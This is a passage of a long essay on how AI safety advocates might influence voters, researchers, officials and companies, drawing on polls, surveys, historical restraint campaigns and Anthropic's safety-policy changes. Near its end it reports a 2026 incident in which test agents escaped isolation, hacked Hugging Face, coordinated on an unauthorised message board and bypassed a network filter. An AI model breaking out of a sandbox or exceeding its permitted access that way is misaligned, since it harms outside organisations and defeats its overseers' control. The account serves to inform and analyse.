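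Ten votes in 1,000 can still decide a close race, and counting the votes an issue moves misses some of the public's influence. If both candidates promise to slow AI down, the issue moves no votes, but voters get what they want whoever wins. Reason suggests that something like this happened with data centres in 2026. Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too.

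A referendum also avoids much of the problem, because people who turn up to vote for other reasons can answer a question about AI without giving up anything else they care about. Local ballots that November had 41 measures on data centres, and opponents of data centres won 39 of them. Measures on superintelligence might do well for the same reason, though a county has little power over it.

Voters who do care about AI also need to know whom to vote for, so reminding them of the danger isn't enough to win their votes. In the NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI.

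### AI researchers

AI researchers are much more likely than the public to have encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Grace, who leads the survey, advocates slowing AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 survey round, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading venues took part. Half of those asked put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. In 2016, the median answer to a somewhat different question, about extremely bad outcomes, was also 5%. The newest answers are from December 2024, before the AI incidents of 2026.

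Wording affected experts' answers too. When another version of the 2023 question asked specifically about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the results suggest that many gave a rough impression rather than a calculation. Advocates have no good reason to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

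Self-selection is a bigger worry. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions assume the perspective of people worried about extinction. The true share answering 5% or more could range from about 7%, if everyone who didn't take part would have answered below 5%, to about 93%, if they would all have answered 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but if sceptics like Dietterich were especially likely to decline, the published figure of half is too high. AI Impacts replies in general terms that people underestimate how robust its methods are.

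Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply that researchers want to stop. In the 2023 round they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. In Grace's two-player game, a player who puts the risk at 5% builds no matter what the rival does, even if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% already accepts that extinction is possible. It might be more useful for an advocate to point out how many colleagues accept it too, since a researcher who feels alone is less likely to object to a project.

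### Company staff and officials

The people closest to the decisions are harder to survey. Many employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, but it can't show what share of their colleagues agreed, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. Palisade Research has published interviews with current and former employees about extinction risk, and Mowshowitz notes that such interviews tend to be with people who have left. He blames this mainly on cultural pressure inside the companies. If he is right, some worried employees are keeping quiet, but former employees may also be more worried than those who stayed.

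National security professionals have been more forthcoming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey whose respondents included former under secretaries and retired flag officers. Most judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This is fairly strong agreement, because they had to weigh the danger against something they value. But former officials can be more candid than serving ones and no longer have to make the decision. The Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral on AI risk, also supported the survey.

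### Whether public opinion moves policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they used a national poll to estimate support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They also identified which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

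On its own, middle-income support predicted whether a policy was adopted. But it made almost no difference once Gilens and Page's statistical model also included the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, which had a large effect. Perhaps ordinary people often got what they wanted only because richer people wanted it too.

The main criticism is that the two income groups rarely disagree, so few cases can show whose wishes affected policy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed about 90% of the time. On the remaining 185 proposals, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. These results look much closer to an even split than to rule by the rich, though they don't show that middle-income opinion caused the outcomes it matched.

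AI may be an issue on which richer and poorer people do differ. In the five-country survey, wealthier people were more optimistic about it and people on lower incomes were more worried. Common Dreams reports that political committees with ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had put more than $55 million into the 2026 races before polling day.

Gilens and Page also found that proposals with 80% public support became policy only about 43% of the time. American government makes it easier to block a change than to pass one, which hurts advocates who want a new law and helps those resisting a bad one. After the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, President Trump issued an order. Schneier writes that it gave the industry much of what it wanted, against the will of voters in Republican and Democratic states.

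Low public attention to the issue might explain how a president could do that safely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the political scientist Jason Barabas for the claim that elites and institutions mainly determine policy when the public isn't paying much attention. On that view, an adviser can usefully cite a 64% majority to a minister, but the minister doesn't have to act until more of the 64% start to care.

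However, voters often start paying attention to an issue because politicians are already fighting over it, and a law may then pass because of the fight rather than the attention. If so, a campaign that raised AI from 22nd place to fifth without any allies in Congress could achieve less than the correlation suggests. The New Mexico experiment avoids this problem because it was randomised, but it changed what legislators knew about their voters, not how much the voters cared.

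## Historical cases of technological restraint and reform

The experiments and polls mostly cover weeks or months, while many of the changes AI safety advocates want would take years. Earlier campaigns have longer records, including seven that tried to hold back a technology, end an industry or change a neglected policy.

| Case | Audience | Request | Time from first request to main result |
|---|---|---|---|
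| Nuclear fission results | Physicists and journal editors | Withhold papers | 16 months |
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists | Pause some experiments, then follow safety rules | Three years to the pause, five to the rules |
| Edited human embryos | Scientists, doctors and legislators in many countries | Start no pregnancies with them | Decades, with no clear start |
| Nuclear power | Residents, voters, courts and governments | Build no reactors, and close existing ones | Nearly 50 years in Germany |
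| Nuclear freeze | US voters, then Congress | A halt to the arms race by both superpowers | Three years to a House vote, but no freeze |
| British abolition | The public and Parliament | End the slave trade, then slavery | 20 years for the trade, 51 for slavery |
| Insulate Britain | The UK government, by way of drivers and the press | Insulate every home by 2030 | 14 months to a much smaller scheme |

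The table leaves out what made people comply, because historians disagree about that in several of these cases.

### Physicists and their journals

In 1935 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British colleagues thought the chain reaction he feared was unworkable and found secrecy alien to science, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard tried again in February 1939, after scientists discovered that uranium atoms could split. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a bomb might be possible, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy.

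By early April, Szilard and his friends had won over prominent physicists in Britain, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Joliot still refused. His team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If the French waited and others published, they could lose the credit and then their funding. On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments.

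Joliot's team faced the same problem as players in the middle range of Grace's two-player game, where each will hold back only if confident that the other will too. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or another leading scientist in America might have made the plan more plausible to them. So the choice of messenger may have mattered as much as the choice of audience.

In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed the plan that worked. He wrote to journal editors suggesting that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few colleagues and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that authors kept the credit for being first. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. For example, Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted a paper in January 1941 on the element now called plutonium, but the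 *Physical Review* did not publish it until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Breit's plan needed the consent of only a few editors, whereas Szilard's had required all the laboratories to trust one another. The war also helped. German troops were defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government did not help, since an official committee had told the physicists to arrange any censorship themselves.

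The effect of the secrecy is less clear. Fermi had found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured a much higher figure and gave up on graphite. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual story that a mistaken measurement decided the matter. They argue that the best German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered, and that Germany had no high-quality coke to spare for making better graphite. If they are right, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon worked, but they would still have had none. Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that his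 efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford. Berg's group was planning to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared the result of putting such genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues, then dropped the experiment.

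Two years later a new method made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences asking it to look into the dangers, and two of them made the letter public. The Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, called in July 1974 for a worldwide pause on some kinds of experiment. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

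The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, agreed to resume the work, and drew up safety guidelines. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made the guidelines a condition of funding, and that researchers with other funding followed them voluntarily.

This request was easy to accept for several reasons. The people who asked for the pause were leaders of the field and were giving up their own experiments. They also promised a conference, so nobody had to agree to stop indefinitely. After Asilomar, a molecular biologist who ignored the rules risked losing a grant, in a field that relied largely on public money. Grace lists legal liability and the threat of legislation among the other factors that seem to have mattered. Berg later admitted that the threat of legislation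 was a concern. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on gene editing, quotes him as saying that the scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

So Asilomar was partly a response to public pressure that had hardly begun, with scientists regulating themselves in the hope that nobody else would. For a while this failed. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes half a decade of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to get court injunctions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. Fredrickson directed the NIH for most of the dispute and wanted science to govern itself, so he may have regretted the public's involvement more than residents did. Congress never passed a law on recombinant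 DNA, and the NIH loosened its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Grace writes that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on research.

No one can say whether the guidelines prevented an accident, because the feared organisms never appeared, even as the rules grew weaker. The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most. It may have done more good by making laboratories more careful in general. Before it, researchers had handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

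The rules also spread abroad without a treaty. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with an important part in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. The Biological Weapons Convention, a formal treaty that came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), did worse. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet officials could rely on the state to hide their work, whereas a biologist who broke the Asilomar rules would have had to hide the work from colleagues, referees and funders.

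The Asilomar organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier. An AI conference could similarly agree on laboratory precautions by leaving out military uses and competition between states, but those are two of the main reasons for the AI race.

It would also lack anything like the NIH, because frontier developers pay for their own research and no grant-giving body can make good conduct a condition of doing it. Biology was already moving the same way in the 1970s. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces how the prospect of cloning genes brought commercial interests into conflict with safety. Stanford applied for a patent on the new method during the moratorium. In 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the method's inventors, founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the venture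 capitalist Robert Swanson. If Pollack had made his telephone call five years later, some of the people he needed to persuade would have been answerable to shareholders.

### Edited embryos

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. Most countries with a policy on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy forbid it. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 such countries out of 96, five of which allowed exceptions, and found none that expressly permitted it. Grace cites human genetic modification as a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, though they never explicitly agreed not to and pursuing it might make them more competitive.

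Scientists and officials built this norm over several decades. *Governing with public engagement* traces American policy from Asilomar through a presidential commission's 1982 report, which distinguished treating a patient's own cells from altering cells that pass to descendants. When CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made editing much easier, some of Asilomar's organisers called for a voluntary ban.

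In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. Other scientists, including many in China, condemned him almost at once. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

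The norm didn't prevent the births, but the punishment probably made a second attempt less attractive. The norm also didn't make scientists who disapproved of the experiment feel obliged to report it. The journalist Jon Cohen reported in *Science* in 2019 that a number of scientists, some in the United States, had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Some tried to talk him out of it, but none raised a public alarm. An AI engineer who hears of a reckless training run might also keep quiet unless the profession expects people to speak up.

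Embryo editing is weaker evidence that disgust can restrain a profitable technology than Grace suggests. Editing adds little for now because parents can already avoid most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos. A government that used it in the hope of smarter citizens would wait 20 years for results that might never come, whereas a company can start making money from a more capable AI model within weeks.

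### Nuclear power

Giving up nuclear power meant giving up a valuable source of electricity. Its opponents addressed nearly everyone, occupying building sites, suing regulators and campaigning in elections. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed reactor, and it never ran. In West Germany, protesters occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

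In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and argued that their effects depended heavily on how open each political system was. French protesters had few ways to influence a centralised state, which went on building reactors despite their opposition. American opponents could intervene in licensing hearings and go to court, which caused delays and added to costs. But American utilities were also cancelling orders because interest rates were high and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

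Accidents brought in many more people. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, the research group Social Change Lab cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as an example of a trigger event and says such events tend to amplify existing movements rather than create new ones. The German movement had been organising for more than a decade before Chernobyl, and for more than three decades when the 2011 Fukushima accident persuaded Angela Merkel's government to speed up the closures.

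The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that shutting German reactors after Fukushima cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced part of the lost power and their air pollution killed people. A movement opposed to anything nuclear was poorly placed to notice that coal was worse. This supports Grace's view that broad opposition can slow a technology without much understanding of it, but also the worry that such opposition will go too far. An equally broad movement against AI might block medical uses, or the research needed to make AI safe.

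### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She wanted a demand that people with no technical knowledge could understand and support. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the proposal. It passed in most of the towns there that voted for Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

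The campaign grew quickly. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot. In May 1983, three years after the campaign started as a typed proposal, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

But the resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected the idea that October. Within weeks of supporting the freeze, the House also voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The political scientist David Meyer argues that politicians absorbed the movement by adopting its language while weakening its demand. This resembles Leicht's warning that a legislator can satisfy a vague public demand with a gesture. But the freeze was a fairly specific demand, so a clear slogan did not prevent politicians from weakening it. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter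 Mondale, who supported a freeze. Many voters evidently wanted both the freeze and Reagan, and had to choose between them.

Reagan nevertheless changed course. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with much of this change. He cites Reagan's remark to his secretary of state in October 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. This is unusually direct evidence because it shows a president privately connecting policy with public pressure.

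The political scientist Beth Fischer instead attributes the change to a series of alarms in autumn 1983, which convinced Reagan, who already hated nuclear weapons, that war could start by accident. One was a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials seem to have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Another was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas, which left Reagan depressed, according to his diary. The film reached about 100 million Americans, but in Fischer's account its effect on Reagan mattered far more than its effect on other viewers.

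The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that American and Soviet scientists who had known each other for years helped persuade Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests unilaterally in 1985. This fits Grace's advice to look beyond one's own government for someone willing to act. The scientists didn't need support from voters, but they did need a Soviet leader who would listen, and several earlier leaders mostly had not.

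### The abolition of slavery in Britain

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to abolish the slave trade. They targeted the trade rather than slavery itself because they thought Parliament was more likely to ban it. Thomas Clarkson travelled to the ports to collect evidence from sailors, William Wilberforce presented the case in the House of Commons, and local supporters gathered signatures. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, toured the country promoting his autobiography.

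Public opinion shifted within five years. By 1792 campaigners had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, and several hundred thousand people were refusing to eat sugar grown by slaves. The Commons voted that year to end the slave trade gradually. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK was referring to this period when he told Transformer that abolitionism offers a hopeful lesson.

The campaign then stalled, as the House of Lords delayed the measure and war with revolutionary France made popular movements look dangerous. Petitioning almost stopped. The next big step, in 1806, was the work of insiders. James Stephen, a lawyer who specialised in shipping, drafted a bill forbidding British subjects to supply slaves to foreign and conquered colonies. The historian Roger Anstey showed that its supporters presented it as a way of weakening Britain's enemies, while Wilberforce kept quiet about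 its humanitarian purpose. The resulting law ended a large part of the British trade, which made the rest easier to abolish. The Commons approved the 1807 Act by 283 votes to 16.

Stephen's bill resembles the CeSIA co-founder's memos, which give an official a reason to act without arguing about extinction. But Stephen was advising politicians after 20 years of public argument, and some of the ministers who took up his bill were already abolitionists, so the same draft would probably have failed in 1786.

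Historians have long argued about whether moral pressure caused British abolition. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery once the sugar colonies were in decline and no longer mattered to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain almost 2% of its national income each year for 60 years. They argue that Parliament was willing to bear this cost partly because governments with narrow majorities needed the votes of religious Dissenters, who cared intensely about slavery. If they are right, the abolitionists succeeded partly because enough people put the issue first, which current polls mostly don't yet show for AI.

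Ending slavery itself took another generation. In the winter of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled, and the violence of the reprisals shocked the British public. The Reform Act of 1832 removed many of the parliamentary seats that slaveholders and their allies had controlled. Petitions with about 1.3 million signatures followed in 1833, and Parliament passed the Emancipation Act that summer. Under the Act, the government paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those freed had to keep working for their former owners without wages until 1838.

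The payment was unjust, and it probably made the Act possible. Breit offered physicists something much smaller, a guarantee that they would keep credit for their discoveries. AI safety advocates seldom discuss what they would offer a company's investors in return for the company stopping, perhaps because the sum would be enormous.

### Insulate Britain

In September 2021 a group called Insulate Britain began sitting down on motorways. Its *WE'RE FACING TYRANNY AND TREASON* demands that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and produce within four months a legally binding plan for every home in Britain by 2030. The public disliked the protests. In February 2022 the group announced that it had failed (The Earthbound Report, *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?*, 2022).

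Social Change Lab disagrees with that verdict. According to Transformer, the group concluded from its research that the protests massively raised the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups gained traction and won real policy changes. Climate Emergency Fund, which had helped pay for the protests, makes a similar claim in *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* about a scheme the government announced in November 2022.

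The protests very likely got people talking about insulation, since the group's name included the word and press reports therefore repeated the demand. Their effect on policy is much more doubtful. The government's main strategy for heating homes appeared in October 2021, at the height of the protests, but according to Peace News it mostly repeated existing policies on insulation. Funding of £1 billion, less than £40 for each home in Britain, came only after energy prices had soared in 2022, which gave any government a reason to help people use less gas.

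If Social Change Lab is right, this is a real-world example of the positive radical flank effect that some experiments found. The effect helped a measure that moderate groups had already designed and that almost nobody opposed in principle. An AI protest might similarly help to pass a transparency law that someone else had drafted, but that law could face more opposition because many people profit from AI, whereas few profit from draughty houses.

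### Choosing cases by their success

People remember most of these campaigns because something came of them, which can badly mislead anyone trying to choose an audience. Suppose advocates made 100 private approaches to decision-makers, of which ten worked, and ran 20 public campaigns, of which four worked. A list of successes would contain ten private approaches and only four public campaigns, even though the public campaigns succeeded at twice the rate. The bias can also favor public campaigns, because a successful private conversation may leave no record, unlike a successful march.

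Some of Szilard's own attempts to influence policy failed. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of such failures by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. He accepts its weaker conclusion, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with, but isn't fully convinced by the stronger one, that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. On scientific self-regulation, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, cite the early NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves, but also list several later episodes that seem to suggest they can't, including accidents at a US government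 laboratory in 2014.

Comparing attempts within one case avoids some of this bias. Physicists rejected secrecy in 1939 but accepted it in 1940, when their countries were at war and a committee protected their credit for discoveries. Large movements opposed reactors in both France and West Germany, but German institutions gave opponents more opportunities to challenge them. Parliament shelved abolition of the slave trade in the 1790s, when petitions peaked, then passed it in 1807, with far fewer petitions but willing ministers. In each comparison, people were already making the argument, and its success depended on something else.

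The cases also differ in how many people had to agree and how much money was at stake. Breit had to persuade only a handful of editors, and Berg's committee a few hundred biologists who mostly knew one another and drew on the same public funds. The heads of the frontier developers are a smaller group than either, but they answer to investors and compete for large revenues. In that respect they are more like the slave traders of Liverpool, who stopped only when Parliament made them.

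Time may be the hardest difference to overcome. Transformer points out that abolition would be too slow a model for anyone who thinks human-level AI is imminent. An advocate who expects superintelligence within five years would have only as much time as the abolitionists had used by 1792, when they had 519 petitions but no Act.

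## What approaches to AI companies and their researchers have achieved

AI safety advocates have been trying to influence AI companies for more than a decade, at first mostly in private. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders persuaded Google to promise an ethics board. Google did not say publicly who sat on it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence without getting it.

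In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar and drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed. But the principles contained no deadlines or measurements, so it was hard to show that a signatory had broken them.

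### Safety policies with triggers

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who had led a large grant-making foundation, worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on a more specific proposal. They asked companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy lists dangerous abilities in advance, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and names the safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with each ability.

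Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. They add that the policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The policy also affected what Anthropic built. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes that without something like it, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The main defence is a set of classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. Installing them took work from many departments, whose staff often had other priorities, and the written policy gave one designated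 officer grounds to insist that the work be done.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, isn't sure that the result justified the effort. He also worries that the policy drew security staff towards preventing model theft and away from duller security fixes across the company. He is judging his own project, but these doubts make his praise for it a little more believable.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

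On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

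Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In May 2025 it turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result does little to persuade them.

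Some safeguards planned for later models were also out of reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher standards in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Williams and Freund explain that the pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might halt its business.

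Anthropic had never committed as firmly as many people thought. A footnote in the original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Yet in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another says that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. Anthropic's board could change the policy regardless of its wording, and advocates who had relied on the pledge could only complain.

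The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worries many advocates most.

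Strong evidence about every competitor would be hard to get. If there were five competitors and Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only 59% of the time. In terms of Grace's two-player game, Anthropic has promised to hold back if the others do, but it may have no reliable way to find out whether they are holding back.

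Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. But they worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken theirs without adding the regular public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

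### The Hugging Face break-in

Six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic had paused some of its training anyway, and so had OpenAI. Both companies had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carried out long series of actions without a person directing each one. It had reduced some of their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. According to The Decoder, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored copies of downloaded files, then reached a machine with an internet connection. OpenAI said early on that the agents had concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions to their test. The agents broke into its systems to look for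 them.

METR investigated and found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

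OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided they didn't need to end the test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in.

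### What made the companies pause

Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

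OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. News agencies linked the pause to different earlier incidents. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

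Advocates had been publicly asking for a pause since March 2023. Companies eventually paused several times within three months of a break-in. The timing and Altman's explanation make it very likely that incidents were the immediate cause. A company whose software has just attacked another firm also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, and might well have stopped even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

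Advocates may deserve more credit for the response to the breach. OpenAI concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as of security, a diagnosis that AI safety researchers had spent years explaining. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of these organisations was METR, where many of the staff had been involved in AI safety for years. Without such organisations, the public might have had only the company's account. The alert in June also suggests that an alert can't stop anything unless people take the incident seriously, though it isn't clear what the staff on call thought they were looking at.

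OpenAI and Anthropic paused mainly to repair their own controls, and the summer's pauses lasted weeks, so the companies probably lost little to competitors. The old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop for years. The pauses therefore don't show that Anthropic was wrong in February about what a company can do alone without losing too much. An advocate who wants time to solve alignment would need a pause much more like the one in the pledge.

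### A letter from more than 1,100 employees

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing that progress. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Kaplan also signed, which was consistent with his objection in TIME to stopping alone.

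The letter was partly the work of advocates. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The organisers probably needed more than a week to collect over 1,100 names, so they had most likely started before the break-in became public. The news may still have persuaded some people to sign.

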